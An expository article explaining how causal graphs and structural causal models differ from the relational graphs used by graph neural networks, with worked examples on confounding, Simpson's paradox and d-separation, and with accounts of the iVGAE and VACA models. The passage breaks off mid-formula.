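# Causal graphs and the graphs used by graph neural networks: how they differ and how causal structure enters learned models

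## What a causal graph is, and what a graph neural network's graph is

A graph is a set of nodes together with edges that join pairs of them. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, a causal graph is a directed graph whose nodes are variables, such as rainfall or blood pressure, and whose arrows mark direct causal influence. In deep learning, a graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as part of its input. The nodes of that relational graph are usually entities, such as atoms, people or web pages, and its edges determine which nodes exchange information during the computation. The two kinds of graph are easy to confuse because their drawings and formulas look alike, but a GNN can predict recovery from illness very well without showing what effect a drug would have.

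### Causal graphs

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first causal graphs, called path diagrams, around 1920 to accompany linear equations relating causes to effects. From the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl extended them to relationships of any form and built a general theory of intervention on them.

Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* why Wright needed a diagram as well as equations. Let x be the severity of a disease, y the severity of a symptom, and y = βx + u, where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. This can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which makes it look as if the symptom caused the disease. Because the equation doesn't show which variable is the cause, Wright added an arrow from x to y.

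The modern version puts the direction into the equations. A structural causal model (SCM) has a set of variables V that the model explains, a set of background variables U that it leaves unexplained, a probability distribution over U, and one equation for each explained variable:

Vᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

The sign := means assignment, as in a computer program. The parents of Vᵢ are its direct causes, and drawing an arrow from each parent to Vᵢ gives the causal graph. Each function fᵢ is a separate mechanism, and the theory assumes that changing one mechanism does not change the others.

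An example that Pearl (2014) used in a lecture has four variables: climate (C), whether the sprinkler is on (S), rain (R) and wetness (W). Climate influences the sprinkler and the rain, and those two influence wetness, which makes four arrows. If the graph has no directed cycles and the background variables are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

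P(c, s, r, w) = P(c) · P(s | c) · P(r | c) · P(w | s, r)

With four yes-or-no variables, an unrestricted joint distribution takes 15 numbers to specify. This one takes only 9 because the graph has no arrow between sprinkler and rain or between climate and wetness.

The assumptions lie in the missing arrows, each of which represents, in Pearl's words, "a claim of zero influence". An arrow that is present only allows for an influence, whose size must still be estimated and may be zero. Leaving out the arrow from climate to wetness means assuming that climate affects wetness only through the sprinkler and the rain. This implies that climate and wetness are independent once S and R are known, which data could contradict. But not everything in the graph can be tested with data, because reversing the arrow from climate to sprinkler, so that the sprinkler affects the climate, gives a graph that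 implies exactly the same independencies.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x, which removes every arrow into X and leaves the arrows out of X alone. If someone switches the sprinkler on by hand, climate no longer has a say in it, and the factor P(s | c) drops out:

P(c, r, w | do(S = on)) = P(c) · P(r | c) · P(w | on, r)

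Finding the sprinkler on is evidence about the climate. Switching it on is not.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions into observational, interventional and counterfactual, which they nickname seeing, doing and imagining. They work through all three with an invented drug. In their example, a quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all resistant people have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else.

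- Observational: among people who took the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not.
- Interventional: if everyone had to take it, 25% would survive. If nobody could, 40% would.
- Counterfactual: of the people who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. No experiment can answer this one directly, since the people in question are dead.

So the drug looks excellent in the records and does harm on average. The culprit is resistance, which is a confounder: a common cause of two variables, here taking the drug and surviving, which makes them correlated without either causing the other. (The drug does affect survival as well, in the opposite direction on average.)

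The 25% can be calculated from the records without running the experiment if the effect is identifiable, meaning that any two models that fit the assumed causal graph and produce the same distribution of observed data also give the same effect. In the drug example, it is enough to have a record of blood pressure, because resistance influences prescribing only through it. All treated patients with high blood pressure survive, as do 1.6% of treated patients without it. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of the population, and weighting the two groups by their shares gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, which is 25%. Data on drug and survival alone would not determine the effect, however many patients were recorded.

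Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. For almost all SCMs, data of one kind are not enough to answer questions of the higher kinds. Answering them also requires assumptions, and a causal graph is one way to write those assumptions down.

### Relational graphs and message passing

Gori, Monfardini and Scarselli introduced the name "graph neural network" in 2005. In *The Graph Neural Network Model*, Scarselli, Gori and colleagues (2009) developed a model that could process molecules, images or pieces of the web without flattening them into a list of numbers. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, described at least eight existing models as variants of a single scheme, message passing.

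The input has two parts. Each node i carries a feature vector xᵢ, a list of numbers describing it: for an atom, perhaps its element and charge. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. One step of message passing computes a new vector for every node. In the notation of Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, in the textbook chapter *Graphs*, it is

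hᵢ = φ(xᵢ, ⊕ⱼ ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where j runs over the neighbours of i. The function ψ computes a message along each edge. The symbol ⊕ stands for some way of combining the messages that ignores their order, such as a sum, an average or a maximum. The function φ turns the node's old vector and the combined message into the new vector. Training normally adjusts ψ and φ, which are small neural networks, and leaves ⊕ fixed.

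Hydrogen cyanide is a convenient example because its three atoms are in a row, H–C–N. Suppose each atom's only feature is its atomic number, and two simple functions replace the trained ones. The message is the neighbour's value minus the atom's own, and the update adds half the sum of the messages to the atom's old value.

| Atom | Old value x | Incoming messages | Sum | New value h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
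| H | 1 | from C: 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| C | 6 | from H: 1 − 6 = −5; from N: 7 − 6 = 1 | −4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| N | 7 | from C: 6 − 7 = −1 | −1 | 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 |

After this step, hydrogen's value depends on carbon but on no atom further away. A second step with the same functions changes it to 3.5 + (4 − 3.5)/2 = 3.75. Because carbon's value of 4 already depends on nitrogen, hydrogen's value now does too. To predict a property of the whole molecule, a final function, which Gilmer and colleagues call the readout, combines the values of all the atoms.

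The same two functions served all three atoms. This parameter sharing lets one trained network process a molecule of three atoms or of thirty. The step is also permutation equivariant. Atoms have no natural order, so the order in which a file lists them should not matter. If the file lists them as N, C, H, the results are 6.5, 4, 3.5, the same numbers in the new order. In symbols, F(PX, PAPᵀ) = P·F(X, A), where F is the whole step, X stacks the feature vectors as rows and P is a matrix that reorders them. Scarselli and colleagues also allowed a separate function for each kind of node. Almost every GNN in use still alternates gathering from neighbours with updating, according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026).

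*Relating Graph Neural Networks to Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) compares this update with the structural equation. Both compute a value for a node from its neighbouring nodes and something specific to the node itself. But an SCM has a different function for every variable, since climate need not act on rain the way rain acts on wetness. A GNN normally uses one ψ for all edges, which makes it difficult to build a causal model from one.

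### The two graphs side by side

| | Causal graph | Relational graph |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A variable | Usually an entity, with variables as its features |
| Edge | A possible direct causal influence, in one direction | A route for messages, often in both directions |
| Cycles | Normally excluded | Allowed |
| Origin | Assumptions, experiments, or causal discovery from data | Part of the input, or an engineer's choice |
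| Missing edge | A claim of no direct influence | No message between those two nodes in one step |
| Deleting edges | Removing all arrows into X represents setting X from outside | The network computes with fewer messages |
| One data point | Gives a value to every node | Can be an entire graph |

The difference in the last row of the table probably causes the most trouble in practice. In a causal graph, one row of a dataset gives a value to every node. For example, one patient supplies values for treatment, severity and recovery, and a thousand patients supply a thousand sets of values for the same three nodes. For a GNN, an entire input graph can be a single data point. QM9, the dataset on which Gilmer and colleagues tested their networks, contains about 134,000 small molecules, each with its own graph. Other tasks, such as sorting web pages by topic, have only one graph, and each labelled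 node is an example. The nodes don't stand for the columns of a dataset in either case.

Usually the difference between an entity and a variable is obvious. An atom is an entity, and its charge is a variable because it could have had a different value. The difference is less clear in a gene network, where the node "gene X" can mean the gene or its measured activity, so the same drawing can be read as either kind of graph. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, warn that edges inferred from observed gene activity may reflect a shared upstream regulator (a confounder), and that protein-binding maps mix direct contact with indirect association. They recommend treating such networks as candidate causal structures until interventions have confirmed them. An ordinary GNN does not distinguish causal edges from edges that only reflect association. It can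 use any edge that helps prediction, and on many real graphs edges help simply because connected nodes tend to have the same label.

Cycles are a problem for an SCM because each variable's value must be computable from its causes. Bareinboim and colleagues assume the variables can be ordered so that each comes after its parents, which means that fixing the background variables fixes all the others. Message passing can handle cycles because it computes values in steps, with each step using the values from the previous one. Even a single chemical bond forms a cycle in the graphs used by Gilmer and colleagues, who represent it as two directed edges, one in each direction. The 2009 model had no fixed number of steps. It repeated the update until the values converged, and Scarselli and colleagues had to restrict the update function to guarantee that there was exactly one solution.

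A causal graph rests on assumptions that, according to Pearl, no observational study can fully verify. A relational graph comes with the data and may be incomplete. Bronstein and colleagues point out that a social network records only the friendships that users have declared, and that a molecule's bonds leave out physical interactions between all pairs of its atoms. Engineers therefore alter these graphs freely, adding edges around a bottleneck or inserting artificial nodes, and keep the changes if predictions improve. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, is in effect a GNN that starts with an edge between every two pieces of text. Making such changes to a causal graph would change the researcher's claims about the world.

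The same goes for a missing edge. Hydrogen and nitrogen have no edge between them in the example, but they do act on each other physically, and leaving out the edge isn't meant to deny this. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, adds that missing edges in an observed network are "not ordinary zeros", because the link may exist but not have been recorded. Cui also classes a GNN as a computational model rather than a probability model, so, unlike in the sprinkler example, there is no factorised distribution from which to read independencies.

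Confusing the two graphs does the most damage when edges are deleted. If we remove the edge between carbon and nitrogen and rerun the first step, carbon's value becomes 3.5 and nitrogen's stays at 7. Only the calculation has changed, so the difference in output measures how much the network relied on that edge, not what breaking the bond would do. An intervention on a variable also cuts only the arrows coming into it, whereas deleting an undirected edge stops messages in both directions. In some systems, cutting one edge does have a causal meaning because the edge is a physical channel. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) gives the example of the synapse between two nerve cells. Setting the first cell's activity alters everything downstream of it, while altering the synapse changes a single channel. Reading an edge this way requires an argument about the particular system,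 and the edge's presence in the input file is not enough.

Two other terms can cause the same confusion. The "causal" attention mask in a language model refers only to order in a sequence. It lets each piece of text receive messages only from itself and earlier pieces. A network's computation graph is a third kind of graph, whose nodes are the operations and intermediate results of a calculation and whose edges show which result goes into which operation.

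## One small dataset read both ways: treatment, severity and recovery

Consider 1,000 invented patients, half with a severe form of an illness and half with a mild form. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among mild cases, 90% of treated patients recover and 70% of untreated ones. Among severe cases, the figures are 40% and 20%. The hospital's records then look like this:

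| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 280 |
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |

The recovery rate is 20 percentage points higher for treated patients than for untreated patients in both the mild and severe groups, yet 10 points lower overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 400 of the 500 treated patients are severe cases, who often don't recover with or without treatment.

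To find out what the treatment does, we need a causal graph. The natural one has three arrows: severity influences treatment, severity influences recovery, and treatment influences recovery. Severity is then a confounder. Setting treatment from outside removes the arrow from severity to treatment, so the treated group would have the same mix of cases as the whole population, half severe and half mild:

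P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

P(recovery | do(untreated)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

The treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.20. This calculation is an instance of backdoor adjustment, whose general form for a treatment x, an outcome y and a set of adjustment variables z is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

The observed rate of 0.50 uses the same recovery figures as the adjustment, but weights them by the share of severe cases among the treated, 0.8, instead of their share in the population, 0.5. The path from treatment back to severity and on to recovery is called a "back door" path because its first arrow points into treatment.

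### Reversing one arrow

Suppose the 1,000 records are the same, but the hospital assessed severity a week after the treatment decision. A randomly chosen half of the patients received the drug, and the drug makes the illness worse. Of those who took it, 80% became severe cases, against 20% of those who did not. The arrow now runs from treatment to severity.

No arrow points into treatment in this graph, so an intervention on treatment removes no arrows. The interventional recovery rates equal the observed ones, 0.50 with treatment and 0.60 without, and the effect is −0.10. The drug still raises the recovery rate by 0.20 at any level of severity. But it also moves 60% of patients from the mild group to the severe group, where the recovery rate is 0.50 lower, and this reduces overall recovery by 0.30. Adjusting for severity would leave out this reduction and give the wrong answer, +0.20.

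Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, makes the same comparison with gender, which a drug cannot change, and blood pressure, which it can. Lindley and Novick had already shown in 1981 that identical tables can call for opposite decisions. Many people feel that a drug cannot help both men and women but harm people overall. Pearl proves that this is true if taking the drug doesn't change the sizes of the groups. That condition holds for gender but fails in the second version of the patient example.

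The records can't settle which way the arrow points, because both graphs reproduce them exactly. With s for severity, t for treatment and r for recovery, the two factorisations are

P(s) · P(t | s) · P(r | s, t) = P(t) · P(s | t) · P(r | s, t)

Each graph needs seven numbers, the same as an unrestricted distribution over three yes-or-no variables. Either graph can therefore fit any table, and data from more patients would not help choose between them. The triangle's edges can be oriented in six ways without creating a cycle, and all six fit. One gives a treatment effect of +0.20, two give −0.10, and the other three give zero because they put recovery before treatment. Those three can be ruled out because doctors don't prescribe on the basis of a recovery that hasn't happened yet, but that knowledge comes from outside the table.

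The causal hierarchy theorem, outlined in the previous section, generalises the example. Bareinboim and colleagues state it in terms of one layer of questions "collapsing" to a lower one. Interventional questions collapse to observational ones if every SCM with the same observational distribution as the SCM that produced the data also gives the same answer to every interventional question. Likewise, counterfactual questions collapse to interventional ones if every SCM that gives the same answers to all interventional questions also gives the same answers to all counterfactual ones. The theorem states that the SCMs for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

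The proof also shows that a collapse never happens for the step from observing to intervening. If the variables depend on one another at all, a rival model with one hidden background variable can produce the same data. In the patient example, the hidden variable would be a patient's "type", one of the eight combinations of severity, treatment and recovery. Sixteen per cent of patients would have the type "severe, treated and recovered", and the shares of the other types would also match the table. Each of the three variables would copy its value from the type, so the model would produce the same records even though no variable has any effect on another.

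Exceptions exist one step higher, for counterfactuals. If X is a fair coin flip and Y always equals X, observations and experiments together determine every counterfactual. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the theorem that uses a topological notion of smallness instead, in which causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager", or topologically negligible, set of models.

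Causal inference from records is still possible, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as ruling it out. They show that observational data determine the effect of every intervention if the causal graph is right and has no unrecorded confounders. The figures 0.65 and 0.50 are both deduced correctly, but from different graphs.

### Message passing when severity is missing

Suppose a graph neural network receives the triangle as its relational graph. This is unusual because the nodes are variables rather than entities, but it makes the comparison exact. Each patient is one graph with three nodes, and messages run both ways along every edge. Assume the network has learned exactly the proportions in the table. A new patient's record shows that they received treatment but leaves severity blank.

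In the first step, the message from treatment changes the severity node's estimate. Before it, the probability that the patient is a severe case was 0.5. Afterwards it is 0.8, because 80% of treated patients are severe. In the second step, the recovery node combines the messages from the other two:

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50

This forecast is right for a patient who arrives already treated but wrong for a doctor deciding whether to treat, at least if severity influences treatment as in the first graph. Deleting the message from treatment to severity leaves the severity estimate at 0.5, and the second step then gives a forecast of 0.65. For an untreated patient, the forecast is 0.60 with the message and 0.45 without it.

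The deleted message ran against the causal arrow, from treatment to severity. Such messages help prediction because an effect is evidence about its cause. Without them, a network would forecast 65% recovery for a group in which 50% recover. Prediction also needs messages along the arrow, from severity to treatment. If the record shows a severe case and leaves treatment blank, the message from severity sets the probability of treatment to 0.8, and the forecast probability of recovery is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36.

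Predicting the effect of an intervention requires deleting the messages in one direction between treatment and severity, and the direction depends on the causal graph and on which variable is set. In the first graph, severity influences treatment. If doctors set treatment, nothing about severity follows from it, so the message from treatment to severity has to be deleted. If they could instead make every case mild, the message from severity to treatment would have to stay, because doctors respond to severity. They would treat 20% of the patients, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74% would recover. In the second graph, treatment influences severity, so the message from treatment to severity has to stay when doctors set treatment. Deleting it would give 0.65 instead of the correct 0.50. An undirected edge doesn't show which of these cases applies.

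Mesinovic and colleagues write that message passing aligns naturally with a causal graph when the edges are causal relationships and the messages carry causal influence. The triangle's edges are causal, but message passing on it still gives 0.50 because one message carries evidence instead of influence. Some networks build in the cut. Zečević and colleagues define an intervention inside a GNN layer, and in *VACA* (2021) messages run only from causes to their effects.

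The cut network can return 0.65 only because the hospital recorded severity for other patients, just as the calculation in the drug example needed a record of blood pressure.

### A common effect and d-separation

In the patient example, severity is a common cause. Common effects behave differently, as in this burglar alarm example. Suppose a break-in and an electrical fault occur independently, each with probability 0.1 on a given night, and the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them occurs. The alarm sounds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Given that it sounds, the probability of a break-in is 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.526, and the probability of a fault is the same.

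Now an electrician finds a fault. The fault is enough to explain the alarm, so the probability of a break-in drops back to 0.1. If the electrician had found no fault, a break-in would have been certain. When nobody knows whether the alarm sounded, the probability of a break-in is 0.1 with or without a fault. The two causes become dependent only when somebody learns about their common effect. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, calls this "explaining away".

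d-separation is the rule for reading such facts off any causal graph. A path is a sequence of edges followed without regard to the direction of the arrows. A node where two arrows on the path meet head to head, as they do at the alarm, is a collider. A set Z of known variables blocks a path if either of these holds:

- some node on the path that is not a collider belongs to Z;
- some collider on the path is outside Z, and so are all its descendants.

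A set of variables Z d-separates two other variables if conditioning on Z blocks every path between them. In the sprinkler graph from the previous section, climate d-separates sprinkler and rain. Conditioning on climate blocks the path through climate, and the path through wetness is already blocked because wetness is a collider outside Z. Learning that the ground is wet opens that second path.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989) show in *d-Separation* that if Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises along the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution.

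This also explains when data can reveal the direction of an arrow. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) proves that two causal graphs without hidden variables fit exactly the same distributions if and only if they have the same edges and the same colliders whose two causes have no edge between them. The theorem is still the standard test, and *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) credits it to Frydenberg as well. The triangle has no collider of this kind because every pair of nodes has an edge, so all six orientations are equivalent. The alarm graph does have one, so break-ins and faults would be independent in the records but normally become dependent once the alarm's state was known. If the arrows ran from break-in to alarm to fault, the two would normally be dependent and become independent once the alarm's state was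 known. Methods that try to learn arrow directions from data use such patterns and assume that the independencies they find are not numerical accidents.

The edges of a relational graph do not encode any of this. Suppose a GNN receives the alarm example as a row of three nodes, break-in, alarm and fault, with undirected edges. After two steps of message passing, the break-in node's value depends on the fault node's, whether or not the alarm's state is recorded. Undirected graphs can also be read as statements about independence, where two nodes are independent given the nodes that separate them. On that reading, this graph makes break-in and fault independent given the alarm and allows them to be dependent otherwise, when the reverse is true. A network with suitable functions could learn to ignore the fault whenever the alarm's state is missing, but it would have to learn this from examples,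 because the edges are the same whether or not the state is recorded.

Geiger and colleagues' algorithm for d-separation makes the difference precise. It searches outward from a node much as messages spread, except that certain pairs of consecutive edges are forbidden, and which pairs are forbidden depends on Z. They also describe a test by Lauritzen and colleagues that uses ordinary connectedness but requires a new undirected graph for each question. This graph keeps only the variables in question and their ancestors, joins any two causes whose common effect is known or has a known consequence, and drops the arrowheads. When the question is whether break-in and fault are independent, the graph leaves out the alarm and has two unconnected nodes. When the question is whether they are independent given the alarm, the graph includes the alarm and an edge between the two causes.

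According to Pearl, adjusting for a single variable Z gives the effect of X on Y if Z is not a descendant of X and Z blocks, in the d-separation sense, every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Severity meets this backdoor condition in the first patient graph but not in the second, where it is a descendant of treatment.

Adjusting for Z can bias the estimate even if Z comes before the treatment. Suppose a blood test taken on admission depends on the patient's income and on a gene, neither of them recorded. Income also influences who gets treated, and the gene influences who recovers. The test result is then a collider on the path from treatment through income, test and gene to recovery. It blocks that path unless we adjust for it, which opens the path and biases the estimate. The same test result would still be a useful input to a model that only predicts recovery. Pearl draws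 a graph with five such variables in which adjusting for one more at a time can reverse the sign of the association at every step, so that the estimate is alternately right and wrong.

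## Building a causal model out of a graph neural network: iVGAE and VACA

The triangle network in the previous section forecast an intervention correctly only after the right message was removed. In 2021 two research groups built that removal into the network. Both start from a causal graph drawn by experts and use it as the relational graph of a GNN. The nodes are variables, such as income and savings, and messages run only from cause to effect. The network has to learn the unknown equations from records and then forecast interventions. One of the groups also wanted its network to estimate counterfactuals.

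### Intervening inside a layer

Zečević and colleagues define an intervention on a message-passing layer as the same computation with some messages removed. If T is the set of variables fixed from outside, nodes in T receive no messages from their parents, and all other nodes receive their usual messages.

In the patient graph, setting treatment removes the message from severity to treatment, so the treatment node keeps the value the doctor chose. Recovery still receives messages from both of its causes. This network has no message from treatment back to severity, the one that distorted the forecast in the previous section, because messages only follow the arrows. The same intervention in the SCM produces the same cut graph, so intervening on the layer is equivalent to running an ordinary layer on that graph.

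### One function for every arrow

Cutting the right arrows does not guarantee that the layer computes the right values. The layer shares φ and ψ across all nodes, so these two functions have to match every equation in the SCM. Zečević and colleagues prove that, for any SCM, there are node features and shared functions φ and ψ for which the layer's output at every node equals that node's structural equation.

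The proof splits each equation into one term per parent and a remainder that contains the noise:

fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ) = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ(Vⱼ) + remainder

The message along the arrow from j to i is then fᵢⱼ(Vⱼ), the combining step ⊕ is a sum, and φ adds the remainder. Suppose X := Z AND U, where each variable is 0 or 1. The split is

X = Z + [U − (Z OR U)]

This correctly gives 1 + (0 − 1) = 0 when Z = 1 and U = 0, and 1 + (1 − 1) = 1 when both equal 1. The message is Z, but the remainder in square brackets also contains Z because the effect of Z on X depends on U. A linear equation would leave only noise there. When a node has several parents, φ normally receives only the sum of their messages, and the proof doesn't show how φ would recover the individual values needed to compute a remainder like this one.

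Sharing ψ and φ across nodes makes the mechanisms harder to learn. In the sprinkler graph, climate is the only parent of both sprinkler and rain. If the node features contain only the variables' values, the shared ψ and φ treat the two nodes alike, although dry weather makes sprinkler use more likely and rain less likely. The features therefore need a label for each variable, and a single ψ has to learn every mechanism in the graph and use the label to select the right one. The theorem guarantees that such a ψ exists but doesn't show how to find it by training.

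The obvious remedy is to stop sharing one network across variables. Kevin Xia and colleagues had proposed neural causal models earlier in 2021. Zečević and colleagues describe these as SCMs in which each structural equation is a separate neural network and the noise terms are uniform between 0 and 1. The patient graph would need three networks, one each for severity, treatment and recovery. Because a neural causal model is itself an SCM, it can represent all three kinds of question, including counterfactuals. Zečević and colleagues also derive a variant with one network per arrow, but concede that without sharing it no longer counts as a GNN. A network for one variable also can't be reused for another.

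### iVGAE

Zečević and colleagues kept the shared functions but required less of them. Their model, the interventional variational graph autoencoder (iVGAE), adapts the variational autoencoder, a standard model for learning a distribution from examples. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network turns a record into a distribution over hidden variables Z, and a decoder network turns values of Z back into a record. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encodings that differ from a fixed simple distribution, the prior. To generate a new record, one draws Z from the prior and decodes it.

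In the iVGAE, both networks are GNN layers on the causal graph, and both make the cut when there is an intervention. For an intervention on variables W, the training objective is

E[log p(V | Z, do(W))] − KL(q(Z | do(W)) ‖ p(Z))

where q is the encoder, p(V | …) the decoder and p(Z) the prior. The first term measures reconstruction, averaged over the encoder's distribution. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance from the prior.

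Zečević and colleagues prove that for any SCM some iVGAE agrees with it on interventions, but agreement here only means that the two models share some of their distributions. The proof also assumes data from several interventions. The theorem therefore guarantees that an iVGAE can fit the results of experiments already run, but not that it will correctly predict the results of new ones.

A further theorem shows that when only observational records exist, an iVGAE built on the causal graph can determine an effect if and only if the graph and the records identify it. If they don't, there are two SCMs that have the same graph and produce the same records but differ in the effect. Each has an iVGAE that matches it, and nothing in the records distinguishes the two. The theorem adapts one by Xia and colleagues about neural causal models.

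This limit matters only when some confounder is unrecorded, because otherwise a correct graph makes every effect identifiable. The experiments don't test it. Zečević and colleagues estimate effects but leave identification aside because, they argue, an iVGAE depends on its data in a way that a neural causal model does not. They report that the model tracked treatment effects in small simulated systems (a chain, a confounded pair and a backdoor structure). On ASIA, a benchmark network about lung disease, it also learned the effects of setting the tuberculosis variable by a fair coin flip.

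An iVGAE cannot answer counterfactual questions about any SCM. "Would this patient have lived with the drug?" involves one person in two situations, so the model must infer the background values that fit what happened and reuse them in the other situation. An iVGAE fits a distribution for each intervention, so it can estimate how many patients recover with treatment and how many without, but it has no step that adds up the probabilities of the background values consistent with both outcomes.

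### How VACA works

*VACA*, from about the same time, describes a variational causal graph autoencoder that does attempt counterfactuals. It has one hidden variable Zᵢ for each observed variable Xᵢ. Zᵢ plays the role of the noise term Uᵢ in an SCM, holding whatever the parents of Xᵢ don't explain, though it need not equal Uᵢ. The decoder computes each variable directly from its own hidden variable and those of its ancestors, rather than from its parents and noise term as a structural equation would. VACA can also use a separate message function for each arrow and a separate update function for each node, which avoids the sharing problem but makes the model less reusable.

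The number of layers matters causally because each layer moves information one arrow further. A network with L layers has L − 1 hidden layers between its input and output.

**The decoder on a chain.** Take X₁ → X₂ → X₃. In an SCM, X₃ depends on the noise terms of all three variables, because X₁ affects X₂ and X₂ affects X₃. In the decoder, each node sees the following:

| Node | After one layer | After two layers |
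|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Z₁ | Z₁ |
| X₂ | Z₁, Z₂ | Z₁, Z₂ |
| X₃ | Z₂, Z₃ | Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ |

With a single layer, X₃ would be independent of Z₁, so the model could not reproduce the correlation between the ends of the chain. The model needs two layers, one of them hidden.

**The decoder on a triangle.** Add the arrow X₁ → X₃. Now a single layer gives X₃ access to Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, which is enough to reproduce the records. It is not enough for interventions. Suppose

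X₁ := U₁, X₂ := X₁ + U₂, X₃ := X₁ + X₂ + U₃

Substituting gives X₃ = 2U₁ + U₂ + U₃. Half of the coefficient 2 comes from the direct arrow from X₁ to X₃ and half from the path through X₂. A one-layer decoder has only one message from Z₁ to X₃, so that message must contribute all of 2Z₁. Setting X₂ to 0 should give X₃ = U₁ + U₃. The decoder cuts the arrow from X₁ to X₂, but the message from Z₁ to X₃ doesn't use that arrow, so the decoder gives 2Z₁ + Z₃.

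A hidden layer solves this. Suppose it computes h₁ = Z₁, h₂ = Z₁ + Z₂ and h₃ = Z₃, and the output layer computes X₃ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃. Without an intervention, X₃ is 2Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃. Setting X₂ to 0 removes Z₁ from h₂ and makes h₂ equal 0, so X₃ becomes Z₁ + Z₃, as required.

In general, the decoder needs at least γ − 1 hidden layers to model interventions, where γ is the length of the longest directed path. It needs only δ − 1 to reproduce the records, where δ is the length of the longest shortest path between connected nodes. The chain has γ = δ = 2. The triangle has γ = 2 and δ = 1, so it is the smallest graph on which a decoder can be deep enough to reproduce the records but too shallow to model interventions.

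*VACA* calls the depth condition necessary, but the triangle shows why it isn't sufficient. Another decoder with one hidden layer could leave h₂ = Z₂ and compute X₃ = 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ at the output. Without an intervention, the two decoders are the same function of Z, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. After the cut, the alternative decoder still gives X₃ = 2Z₁ + Z₃. The right depth makes the correct routing possible, but the training objective doesn't enforce it.

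The results of a test with zero, one and two hidden layers are consistent with this. The figures are maximum mean discrepancies multiplied by 100. This metric is a distance between the model's samples and the true distribution, so lower is better.

| Hidden layers in decoder | Triangle, records | Triangle, interventions | Chain, records | Chain, interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8 | 48.5 | 9.7 | 17.2 |
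| 1 | 9.2 | 19.9 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 14.1 | 4.4 | 6.6 |

The first hidden layer brings the biggest improvement on the triangle, as the theory predicts. But the interventional discrepancy is still 19.9 with one hidden layer, and adding a second, which the theory doesn't require, reduces it further.

**The encoder.** The encoder maps a record back to the hidden variables and should have no hidden layers. In the chain, U₃ is the part of X₃ that X₂ doesn't explain, so once X₂ and X₃ are known, X₁ gives no further information about U₃. One encoder layer correctly computes Z₃ from X₂ and X₃. A second layer would also pass information from X₁ to Z₃ through X₂. In the triangle, an extra layer would do no such harm, because every ancestor of X₃ is already a parent. The rule matters for graphs in which some variable has an ancestor that is not also a parent. Having no hidden layers limits how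 far information travels but not how complicated the functions are, since the message and update networks can be any size.

### Interventions and counterfactuals in VACA

To predict the effect of an intervention, VACA removes the arrows into the chosen variable and encodes the value it is set to on the cut graph. It draws the hidden variables for all other variables from the prior, then decodes on the cut graph. For a counterfactual, it follows the same steps but infers those other hidden variables from the person's own record.

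Given the triangle equations and a record with X₁ = 1, X₂ = 3 and X₃ = 6, what would X₃ have been if X₂ had been 0?

1. Abduction: encode the record on the full graph. An ideal encoder recovers the noise terms Z₁ = 1, Z₂ = 3 − 1 = 2 and Z₃ = 6 − 1 − 3 = 2.
2. Action: cut the arrow into X₂, encode the value 0 on the cut graph, and put the result in place of Z₂.
3. Prediction: decode on the cut graph, which gives X₃ = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

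If the noise terms average zero, the interventional answer for the whole population would be 0 on average. This individual's answer is 3 because Z₁ and Z₃ carry over from the record. The iVGAE has no step that carries these values over.

Whether the answer is correct is another matter. VACA assumes a known causal graph and no hidden confounders. These assumptions make interventions identifiable from the records, but not counterfactuals in general. Stumpf and Quinzan (2026), in *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, construct a family of models that shows this with two variables. A special case compares

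Y := aX + √(1 + X²) · W and Y := aX + W₁ + X · W₂

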